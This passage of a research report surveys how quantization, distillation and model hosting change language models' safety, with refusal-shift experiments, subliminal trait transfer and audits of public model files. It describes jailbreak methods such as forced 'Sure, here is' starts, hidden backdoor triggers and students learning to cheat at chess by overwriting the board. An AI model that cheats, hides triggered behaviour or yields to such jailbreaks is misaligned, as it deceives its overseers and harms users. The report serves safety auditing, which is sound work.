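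Much of the disagreement probably comes from the limit of 128 tokens per reply, which cut off many replies that began like a refusal and then started to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the AI judge usually did so only if the reply contained the harmful content itself. For two of the three models, agreement between Kaya and the judge fell below the level set in advance. The plan in that case was to label 100 extra pairs, but Kaya, the only human annotator, did not label them. With Llama Guard as a second AI judge, the measured shift was +11.0.

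After conversion, Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak-style prompts, both harmful and harmless. It fulfilled 34.8 percent of the harmful ones, down from 45.0 percent, with 54 prompts changing to non-compliance and 13 to compliance. It refused 15.2 percent of the harmless ones, up from 9.5 percent. The odds of complying fell by about 35 percent on the harmful prompts and 41 percent on the harmless ones, so conversion seems to have made the model more likely to refuse prompts in this style without making it better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The comparison on jailbreak-style harmless prompts was not part of the registered plan and used only 210 prompts.

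When Kaya made Llama begin its answers to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the drop in compliance disappeared. An auditor would have had to test both free and forced starts to detect Llama's shift and Qwen2.5-3B's, which appeared only with forced starts.

Qwen3-4B may also have become more compliant. Its 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often on an earlier set of 200 jailbreak prompts, but the gap shrank to 3.8 points on the 400 new ones and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. However, the build also complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench, a separate set of harmful requests, and refused the jailbreak-style harmless prompts 8.6 points less often.

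### Reversing, shuffling and scaling the error

Let $W$ be the source model's weights and $Q(W)$ the weights after rounding and restoring. The rounding error is

$$E = Q(W) - W$$

Kaya built 16-bit models by adding various versions of $E$ to $W$. The second column below shows what each version would add to a group of four weights whose rounding errors are −0.02, +0.03, −0.01 and 0. The last two columns give the change in compliance in the test where that model had shifted.

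| Added to the weights | Example | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | −0.02, +0.03, −0.01, 0 | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Half the error | −0.01, +0.015, −0.005, 0 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | −0.04, +0.06, −0.02, 0 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed error | +0.02, −0.03, +0.01, 0 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three builds | 0, −0.02, +0.03, −0.01 | −1.8 to +2.7 | −7.3 to −1.0 |
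| Random noise, three builds | +0.025, −0.015, +0.020, −0.012 | −2.5 to +2.0 | +0.3 to +6.5 |

The first row checks the method. Adding the real error by hand gave nearly the same shifts as the actual 4-bit builds, so the shifts come from the weights, not from the code that runs 4-bit models. The Qwen build with the hand-added error shifted by only 0.7 points on the first 150 prompts, and Kaya had to rerun it on all 562 to get a clear answer.

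Shuffling keeps the same errors in each group but assigns them to different weights. Random noise replaces the errors and keeps only their overall size. If any disturbance of that size pushed Qwen2.5-3B towards compliance, these six builds should have shifted about as far as the real one, but their average shift was +0.4 points. Llama's six builds shifted by an average of −1.1 points, compared with −10.3 for its real build.

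The reversed and scaled errors test whether the change follows the error itself. If $g$ is the share of requests the model fulfils, then for a small multiple $a$ of the error,

$$g(W + aE) - g(W) \approx aG + a^2 H$$

$G$ is the part of the effect that changes sign when the error does, and $H$ is the part that stays the same. Setting $a$ to 1 and then to −1 shows that $G$ is half the difference between the effects of the real and reversed builds, and $H$ is half their sum. This gives $G = +4.6$ and $H = +1.6$ for Qwen2.5-3B, and $G = -7.0$ and $H = -3.3$ for Llama. Most of each shift therefore depends on the sign of the error. The reversed builds did not differ significantly from their source models, but each clearly differed from its real 4-bit build. The half-size and double-size builds fall roughly on the same line.

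This is good evidence against a fixed tendency in Qwen2.5-3B, but the evidence is weaker for Llama. Its three shuffled builds averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and its three noise builds averaged +2.5. The overall average is near zero because these partly cancel. The two kinds of control may differ because shuffling preserves the sum of the errors in each group and random noise does not.

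The controls also don't show that rounding is an unusually harmful disturbance. Llama's real build is less than two standard deviations from the average of its six random builds, which have a standard deviation of about 5 points. One of the noise builds raised compliance by 6.5 points. Reversing the sign of any small error with a roughly linear effect would also reverse its effect. The results fit a simpler account in which every pattern of errors raises or lowers refusal by some amount, and the rounding error in a 4-bit build is one such pattern.

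Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, found much the same with a harmless behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for pandas, then rounded it to 4 bits by two methods whose errors differed in size by about 4 percent. One method raised the preference to about 1.3 times its original strength, and the other cut it to about 0.3 times. Four random shuffles of the first method's errors gave strengths from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original, a range that includes the results of both real methods. A preference of similar strength that came from ordinary text about pandas was much more stable, although that training had also changed the weights less.

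### Bits and likelihood as predictors

Kaya measured each build's lost capability by how much it lowered the probability of the source model's own answers to 200 harmless prompts. The loss is in nats per token, where 0.144 means the typical token became about 13 percent less probable.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B loss | Qwen2.5-3B shift | Llama-3.2-3B loss | Llama-3.2-3B shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
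| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 | 0.038 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | 0.080 | +4.8 | 0.032 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | failed build | excluded | 0.043 | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 | 0.069 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | not comparable | −1.2 | not comparable | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's, while MXFP4, which stores weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers, reproduced Llama's but not Qwen2.5-3B's. Llama's shift ranged from −10.3 to +1.0 points across three formats with the same number of bits per weight. Using more bits did not reliably prevent a shift either. At 5.00 bits per weight, a version of the default format with groups of 32 weights still raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by 4.1 points, while Q4_K_M, a format from the program llama.cpp, caused no significant shift.

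The change in a model's likelihood does not reliably predict whether its refusal behaviour will change. MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other working format but did not change its forced-start behaviour. The Llama build with half the rounding error lost only 0.005 nats per token, which a routine check would probably miss, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts still fell by 5.8 points. The same problem arises when developers round the key-value cache instead of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) reports that Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 percent.

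In the table, MXFP4's errors in Llama are almost unrelated to the default format's (cosine similarity 0.07), yet both formats reduced compliance. This counts against the idea that only the exact pattern of errors matters, but only weakly, because two unrelated patterns would shift compliance in the same direction half the time by chance. Taken together with the shuffled builds, it suggests that Llama may have some tendency to comply less regardless of the exact pattern.

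Kaya also looked for a warning sign in the refusal direction, but measurements of that direction can't yet replace reading the model's replies. The default build moved Qwen2.5-3B's internal state away from refusal, as expected, but so did MXFP4 and one of the random-noise builds, neither of which made the model significantly more compliant. The default build moved it even further in the free-start test, where behaviour didn't shift significantly. Chhabra and Khalili, whose 2025 study Kaya cites, had found that 8-bit and AWQ quantization barely changed the direction itself. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) argues that such a comparison needs its own null, because a similarity of 0.98 can still be a larger rotation than estimation noise would produce.

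### Why some answers flip and others don't

Several other studies from 2026 explain changed answers through the margin, which is how strongly a model favours one option over another. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that a developer or another program can pick the better one. They treat rounding as random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the margin $m$, so a decision flips with probability

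$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation flips 31 percent of the time, and a margin of two flips about 2 percent of the time. At least 89 percent of the flips they observed had margins under two standard deviations. In one model, 60 decisions got worse and 59 got better, so its accuracy hardly moved.

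The formula overestimated the number of flips in all 30 of their tests on reward models, typically by 20 to 45 percent. For one chat model acting as a judge, it underestimated them, predicting 23.6 percent when 37.6 percent flipped. Kaya, Razan and Shivam found a similar problem with refusal when they compared random noise with real 4-bit errors. The noise predicted too few flips, and the refusals that broke were the source model's weakest.

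Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama propose a different mechanism: rounding shrinks margins by roughly the same factor. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this account predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of 1.0 point. Shrinking makes weak decisions easier for some other disturbance to overturn, but it can't turn a refusal into compliance by itself, since a positive margin multiplied by a positive number stays positive.

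*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Most compression methods changed next-token choices about as often as random noise that shifted the model's predictions by the same amount, and they reduced margins about as often as they increased them.

This seems to conflict with Kaya's result, but the two studies measure different things. Almeida Felicio counts how many decisions change, and Kaya measures which way they go on one kind of request. Both results can hold if rounding changes the margin for complying with a request from $m$ to

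$$m' = m + b + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ varies from prompt to prompt and $b$ is the same for all prompts of that kind. The first produces changes in both directions, as in the 8-bit builds. The second pushes them all one way, as in Llama's 54 changes against 13. The size of the error largely determines $\varepsilon$, while $b$ depends on its pattern and can have either sign. Nobody has fitted this combined model to refusals.

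It would also explain why averages over many models look reassuring. Prasad and Pal (2026) found in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* that 4-bit rounding left the attack success rate the same or lower in seven of nine models but raised it from 18.5 to 36.0 percent in SmolLM3-3B.

### Certifying a recipe or a build

The default recipe made one model more compliant with harmful requests and another less compliant, so it cannot be certified as preserving refusal. Kaya tested only three models, each with 3 to 4 billion weights. Larger models may shift less, but the study gives no way to predict whether another model's compliance will rise or fall, or by how much.

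Q4_K_M is the best candidate for an exception. It caused no significant shift in either model that Kaya tried, and none of Kadadekar's Q4_K_M builds changed refusal by more than 3 points. But the 95 percent interval for Llama runs from −0.8 to +6.0, so a moderate rise in compliance is still possible. Even if Q4_K_M caused no failures in seven source models, it could still cause failures in up to a third of others.

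A certificate for one build is more realistic. Rounding to the nearest value uses no calibration data or random seed, so the same source model and software should produce the same weights. The certificate would no longer apply if the source model changed, even slightly. In Masud and Shefa's experiment, light fine-tuning left the rounding errors similar to those of the original model, with cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.96, but rounding still strongly affected the newly learned preference.

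The auditor also needs enough prompts. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) gives a bound on the smallest shift that a paired test can reliably detect. If 18 percent of labels change, as in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama, it takes about 565 prompts to detect a shift of 5 points and about 3,500 to detect a shift of 2 points.

A developer who wants to make a claim about the recipe could publish the shift for every source model tried and the spread from a few shuffled or random errors of the same size. If that spread is 5 points for a new model, a 4-bit build of it needs a full refusal test, even if the recipe has done well on other models. The extra work is modest for small models. Kaya ran every build, control and judgement in the study on one Apple computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, in about 108 hours.

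## Traits that pass from teacher to student in distillation

A student model can acquire a trait from its teacher even when the training text shows no sign of that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 preprint published in *Nature* in 2026. In their main experiment, a language model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model came to prefer owls after training on those numbers. Hughes, in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, reported that students also learned violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

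### How the experiment works

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They told the teacher in its system prompt that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then had it continue lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550" with more three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except such numbers and separators. They then trained a student, the same Qwen model without the cat instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. To test it, they asked the student each of 50 questions 100 times and counted the answers that mentioned cats.

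Training on any number sequences might change a model's favourite animal, so the experiment needs a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) used two kinds of control to study a more worrying trait, cheating at chess, for example by overwriting the state of the board. They induced cheating in a Qwen3.6-27B teacher by altering its internal states. Three students each trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number sequences, and on average they tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students of the unaltered model, and students of teachers with random alterations of the same strength, cheated in at most 7.3 percent of games. Each rate comes from only 64 games per student, but the gap is too large to be noise.

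The same researchers trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names, compared with a teacher rate of 95.5 percent, and never on other prompts. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. Students that learned from the numbers alone, without these probabilities, needed 50 times as much data to pick up the French habit and showed it at most 17.0 percent of the time.

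### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a single small training step. A simplified version, for a student that minimizes squared error, takes only a few lines. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights that teacher and student share at the start, and let $L$ be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher takes one small step towards the trait, $a = -\eta\nabla L(\theta_0)$. On some unrelated input, let $J$ be the table of how much each output changes with each weight, so the teacher's outputs move by about $Ja$. The student now takes a small step $b$ to imitate those outputs:

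$$b = \lambda J^\top J a, \qquad \nabla L(\theta_0)^\top b = -\frac{1}{\eta}\,a^\top b = -\frac{\lambda}{\eta}\,\lVert Ja\rVert^2 \le 0$$

The second expression is the approximate change in the student's trait loss. It is never positive, and it is negative whenever the teacher's step changed the teacher's outputs on that input. Suppose a model's preference for owls depends on a weight $u$, and the numbers it outputs depend on $u + v$. If the teacher's step raised $u$, the student is trained only to match the higher sum, so training raises both weights and strengthens the student's preference for owls.

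If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, and nothing guarantees the sign. The theorem also gives no guarantee for long training runs. Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested such runs in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, using a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the set-up, in which the network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learns to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on random noise, yet acquires some of the teacher's ability to read digits. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's steps stayed weakly aligned with the trait throughout training. A published countermeasure reduced the alignment but did not stop the transfer.

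Experiments with language models support the claim that teacher and student must share a starting point. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then trained students on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A Qwen student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9 percent. Most hybrid conversions meet the condition because the student starts with most of its teacher's weights.

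In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain the transfer as a shift in the models' internal states. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's states in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The explanation also predicts some cases where a preference doesn't pass. For four of 16 animals, adding the direction to the original model never produced the preference, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. The explanation is probably incomplete, because Dubiński and colleagues could not fully reproduce the letter-counting skill with any single direction.

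### What the 2026 replications changed

The effect depended heavily on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, as LoLCATs does, and found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Cat preferences passed best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank and colleagues found the same in three models, and found that the effect occurred only with an optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately.

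Nief and colleagues therefore call subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, while Blank and colleagues treat the low rank as part of the mechanism. Either way, a developer who trains all of a student's weights has less reason to worry about hidden preferences, but many services that let customers fine-tune models use LoRA. The digit-reading experiments show that the effect can also occur without LoRA in small networks.

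The second discovery was that a trait can appear under one system prompt and vanish under another. The table shows how often Qwen students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves, in percent, at rank 32:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with none | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's usual prompt | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
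| "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI..." | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

An auditor who tested the last student with Qwen's usual prompt would find almost no interest in wolves. The paper compares every result with a single baseline of 8.9 percent, but that seems wrong for any one test prompt. The rank-2 student trained with Qwen's prompt had learned little, yet it mentioned wolves 1.0 percent of the time with that prompt and 16.8 percent with ChatGPT's. The results for students tested with a different prompt from the one used in training may therefore show no transfer at all, and a fair test needs a control under each prompt.

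Other follow-ups found more ways for traits to pass to students. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of students, each on the previous student's output, and found that a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along the chain. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students sometimes acquired a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced the teacher with a judge that only scored the student's answers. The judge's trait reached the student in 17 of 48 experimental conditions, two of which the researchers had excluded as invalid before using the judge.

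### When the teacher has lost its refusals

Preferences for wolves are easy to measure, but an auditor cares more about refusals. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened refusal in two teachers by pushing their internal states away from the refusal direction. Each teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless requests, and a student from the same original model trained on the answers. The table gives the number of harmful requests, out of 100, that each model fulfilled:

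| Strength of the push | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student | Llama-2 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 23 | 12 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 59 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 83 | 41 | 94 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 92 | 60 | 97 | 33 |

The researchers measure how much passed on by dividing the student's increase over its control by the teacher's increase. For the last Qwen pair, this gives $(60-6)/(92-4) = 0.61$. Both students answered the same harmless prompts in training, so the extra 54 fulfilled requests come from the altered teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning adds at most two.

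It is less clear that the transfer was hidden. The teachers wrote ordinary prose, and a teacher with weakened refusals may add fewer warnings to harmless answers, which a careful reader could notice. Unlike Dubiński and colleagues, the researchers did not push the teachers in random directions for comparison, so some of the loss could come from disturbing the teacher in any way. But a filter for harmful content would have let all of this data through, because none of the requests was harmful.

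The Llama-2 results show why auditors should not infer too much about a student from its teacher. At a strength of 0.15, the teacher fulfilled 45 of 100 harmful requests and its student fulfilled five. The control fulfilled two, and 100 prompts are too few to show a real difference between the student and the control. Judging by these requests, rejecting the student because of its teacher would have been a mistake.

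### Safety after ordinary distillation

Developers normally distill models to transfer ability and rarely start with a sabotaged teacher, but safety can still fall. Li, Zhen and colleagues compared 32 models and ranked the R1-distilled family, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning written by its R1 model, among the least safe. With an added passage urging the model to comply, the distilled 70-billion-weight Llama model fulfilled 58.6 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, against 7.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

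That comparison probably uses the wrong source model. DeepSeek lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a later release, as the starting point for its 70-billion-parameter student, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two Llama versions. Two of the other students started from Qwen models that had not been instruction-tuned, so they had little learned refusal for distillation to remove.

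The results are also more mixed than the paper's general conclusion that simple distillation of reasoning systematically weakens safety. On SorryBench, when prompts ended with a passage urging compliance, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 16.1 percent of them, compared with 9.0 percent for the version distilled from R1. When the passage appeared at the start of the model's own reply, the figures were 36.5 and 37.3 percent. Li, Zhen and colleagues attribute such differences to the balance between safety and other goals in the training data. The shared-start mechanism is unlikely to be the cause, because R1 and its students come from different model families.

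von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, compare distillation with pruning and quantization on the same two source models. Their safety score averages three results as percentages of the source model's: resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer requests that only look harmful. The table sets it beside a similar score for knowledge:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B knowledge | Llama-3.1-8B safety | Qwen2.5-7B knowledge | Qwen2.5-7B safety |
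|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Wanda, half the weights pruned | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights pruned | 85.5 | 100.9 | 93.4 | 78.3 |
| Minitron-Width, distilled | 95.1 | 84.2 | not tested | not tested |
| Low-Rank Clone, distilled | not tested | not tested | 91.9 | 71.9 |

Low-Rank Clone has the lowest safety score of all 17 builds in the study. Its developers compressed the teacher's weight matrices to make the student, then trained the student on 20 billion tokens. Minitron also prunes before distilling. Neither result shows how much of the harm came from shrinking the model and how much from the training that followed. An auditor could find out by testing the compressed model before distillation, though its output may be too incoherent for a refusal test to be informative.

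Across the 17 builds, the correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. With so few builds, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.45. Individual builds give stronger evidence that a model can lose safety while keeping its performance. GPTQ keeps 99.9 percent of Llama's knowledge score but only 84.4 percent of its safety score. The safety score can also hide changes, because a build that refuses less loses points on harmful requests and gains them on harmless ones.

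### When distillation carries safety across

Distillation can also make a student safer. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B to teach SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. SafeLM's developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages and adding refusals. Safety learned that early tends to survive later fine-tuning, but SafeLM is weak at general tasks. During distillation, the researchers also trained the student on general instructions so that it kept its abilities.

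Every model in the table also learned from standard safety examples. The middle columns show the percentage of harmful requests that each fulfilled, averaged over four benchmarks, before and after one round of fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Model | Before | After | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.4 |
| Student without distillation | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.0 |
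| Ordinary safety-trained teacher, student's own text | 1.78 | 15.82 | 48.1 |
| SafeLM as teacher, teacher's text | 0.31 | 15.47 | 46.5 |
| SafeLM as teacher, student's own text | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.2 |

All five models looked safe before the mathematics training. The fourth looked safer than the student without distillation before that training, but was slightly less safe after it. The benefit lasted only when a deeply safe teacher corrected text that the student had written, so that the student learned from its own mistakes, as in OPAL. At the places where the original student had produced harmful words, training on the student's own text lowered the probability of those words far more than training on the teacher's text did.

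The last two rows also differ in the direction of the divergence, as in the experiment by Raje and colleagues on hybrid models, so the source of the text may not explain the whole difference in results.

Unlike an owl preference, this safety transferred between model families. After fine-tuning, a Llama-3.2-3B student fulfilled 11.57 percent of harmful requests, against 18.74 percent without distillation. The method had to match the two models' different tokens carefully, since with cruder matching the student fulfilled 23.58 percent, which is worse than with no distillation. The models did not need the same starting weights, probably because the training text dealt openly with harm and refusal, so what the student learned did not depend on hidden features of one model's weights.

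Together, the studies suggest that the student's safety depends on what the teacher demonstrates in situations where the student might comply with a harmful request. The student may lose its refusals while learning something else if the training text rarely covers those situations. When the text does cover them, a safe teacher can pass on its refusals even to an unrelated model. An unsafe teacher can damage the student's safety even through harmless text if the two models share starting weights. Later training also matters, since the distilled student was no safer than the student without distillation when harmful examples made up 20 percent or more of the fine-tuning data.

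### What a record of the teacher tells an auditor

Cloud and colleagues conclude that a safety evaluation may need to examine where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. Konig and colleagues similarly call for audits of distillation that go beyond reading the data. Knowing which model was the teacher is useful mainly because an auditor can then test the teacher, where a trait is usually stronger than in the student.

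With the French backdoor, if an auditor happened to use three prompts with female names and the answers were independent, the teacher would answer at least one in French more than 99.9 percent of the time, and the student about 55 percent of the time. If no prompt contained a female name, the auditor would miss the habit in both models. The teacher's record would help most if someone had already found the trigger and written it down.

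A record can also help an auditor choose which tests to run on the student. The student that loved wolves showed this preference only with the right system prompt, so the auditor should know which prompt the developer used in training. Shang and colleagues' students differed only after further fine-tuning, so a buyer who plans to fine-tune a model should ask what kind of safety training its teacher had, and repeat the refusal test after fine-tuning. A sufficiently thorough test of the student would find either problem without a record, but the record makes the auditor more likely to think of that test.

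A useful record would include the student's exact starting checkpoint, which would also have prevented the doubtful Llama comparison. It would also include the teacher's version and system prompt, and any model that filtered the data or scored the answers. It should specify whether the student learned from text or from probabilities, and which weights the developer trained. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the seeds used in training, so the developer should keep the data itself. Traits can persist through several generations of students, so the record also needs to cover the teacher's own teachers.

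Some evidence of acquired traits remains even if the records are lost. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies these traits from the change in the student's weights, using directions for individual words that the researchers compute from the starting model. The method requires the starting model and the weight update, but no training data. According to the same paper, most of the transfer depends on a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would have predicted different tokens. A developer who keeps the data and the teacher could look for those positions directly.

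An auditor who can rerun the training can do better by having the student's starting model answer the same prompts and training a control student on its answers. Comparing the two students shows what the teacher contributed to each behaviour the auditor tests. A control for Konig and colleagues' students would require fine-tuning a second model on at most 1,000 short answers. Minitron took about 200 billion training tokens, so few auditors could afford a control for it, and the rest would have to rely on the developer's records.

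## Public model files and hosted models

An auditor who reruns a conversion has the source model and the recipe, but most users have neither. They download a file that someone else has quantized or send prompts to a company that runs the model for them. In August 2026, *Broken on Arrival* tested 305 files from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, and 22 files that volunteers had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

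### Seven files that could hardly write code

The 305 files were all those in 15 model lines that could follow instructions and write code, were at most 8 gigabytes, and had their precision in their names. Of these, 291 were quantized and 14 were 16-bit versions. Each file was first tested on 15 easy programming tasks. It was then tested on all 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, if it had solved two or fewer of the easy tasks and the high-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. A file counted as non-functional if it solved fewer than 10 percent of the HumanEval+ tasks.

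Seven of the Ollama files (2.3 percent) failed. Six of them solved none of the 164 tasks, and the other solved six tasks. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most four billion weights, and 14.6 percent of the 48 files of that kind failed. Four of the failed files were builds of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two were builds of Llama 3.2 1B, and one was a build of Phi-3.5-mini.

Some of the broken files still produced fluent text. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, one 3-bit Qwen build wrote a sensible introduction, the function's name and a description of what it does, but no working code.

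The count of seven is a minimum. None of the 66 sampled files that had passed the screen was non-functional, but a sample of that size can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 percent among the rest. The tests also covered only Python programming, so a file that passed could still have lost its refusals.

### Rebuilding a file to find the cause

To find out what had gone wrong, the researcher rebuilt five of the seven files from the developers' original weights, using the recipe suggested by each file's metadata. The stored weights matched exactly in all five, so the files were undamaged and the problem came from the recipe's effect on those models.

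The recipe had rounded the weights without calibration data. The program llama.cpp can also estimate which rounding errors matter most by using an importance matrix, which records how strongly a sample of text activates different parts of the model. With an importance matrix, the 2-bit Qwen build went from solving none of the 164 tasks to solving between 106 and 113, depending on the sample. Two of the three 3-bit builds rose from 0 to between 76 and 89, and the third solved at most 30. Ollama's 4-bit file of the same model solves 132. Nobody has explained why the calibrated 2-bit build beats the calibrated 3-bit ones.

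The same uncalibrated recipe worked on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, whose 2-bit and 3-bit builds solved 13 to 15 of the 15 easy tasks. An auditor who had tried the recipe only on that smaller model would have had no reason to expect it to fail completely at 3 billion weights.

The first version of the study gave a different diagnosis. It concluded that Ollama's Qwen and Phi files were defective because another publisher's files worked. But the other publisher had used calibration, so the files differed in recipe as well as publisher. Different publishers can also distribute the same file. The broken Phi file appears on Hugging Face under three other names, once with different metadata, so an auditor who used one of those as an independent check would have been comparing the file with itself.

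A perplexity check would have revealed a problem here, since perplexity in the five rebuilt cases was between 27 and 5,700 times that of the 16-bit model. This failure was much cruder than the loss of refusals in some of Kadadekar's builds, where text quality hardly changed.

### When the baseline is broken too

All 12 versions of deepseek-coder-1.3B in the library did badly, including the 16-bit one, which solved 16 of the 164 tasks. DeepSeek had reported 65.2 percent on the original HumanEval, using its own prompt. The quantized versions are about as bad as the 16-bit version, so these files don't count towards the seven, and a paired comparison with the 16-bit version would have missed the problem.

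The files may fail because they lack a setting that tells the software how to split text into tokens, although 14 other files without it work. Whatever the cause, an auditor should take the baseline from the developer's own release, because a 16-bit file in a public library has already been converted from another format. The auditor should also check that the baseline reproduces the developer's published scores.

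A fault outside the weights can look like a bad conversion. Two of the volunteers' files, both builds of deepseek-coder-6.7B, solved 16 and 18 of the 164 tasks. They lacked a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, so the software used a generic one. With the right template, the same weights solved 98 and 101.

The 15-task screen takes about 30 seconds per file on a consumer graphics card. Even so, the library was still distributing the five rebuilt files unchanged when the researcher downloaded them again in October.

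### Three links between an evaluation and a hosted model

Someone who downloads a file can test it and know that the same file will be there tomorrow. With a hosted model, the user has to rely on a chain of custody, which needs three links:

- **The evaluated version.** The safety report names the exact version that the developer tested.
- **The served version.** Each reply identifies the version that produced it.
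- **A rule for re-testing.** The provider explains which changes lead to a new evaluation, or limit what the old one still covers. Some of these duties are also legal ones.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* (2026) looked for these links in the public documents of seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 had a complete chain. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, scored nine developers and seven hosts on a similar question, and their results for the developers show where the chain breaks:

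| What the developer provides | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A version name documented as fixed | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name stands for | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match a reply to a safety report | 0 |
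| A usage policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Most of these companies publish serious evaluations, but these mainly lack a clear link to the model in use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Paying customers can call a version named gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

Anthropic was the only developer to name the version it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. Anthropic says it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

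A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" stood for ten successive releases in 19 months.

Of the seven hosts, only Together AI published the numerical precision at which it runs each model. It lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 4-bit MXFP4, while Groq offers the same model without stating its precision. Customers of the other six hosts can't tell from the documents whether they are using a quantized version of a model, which is the most important gap for anyone auditing conversions.

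### What public documents can't settle

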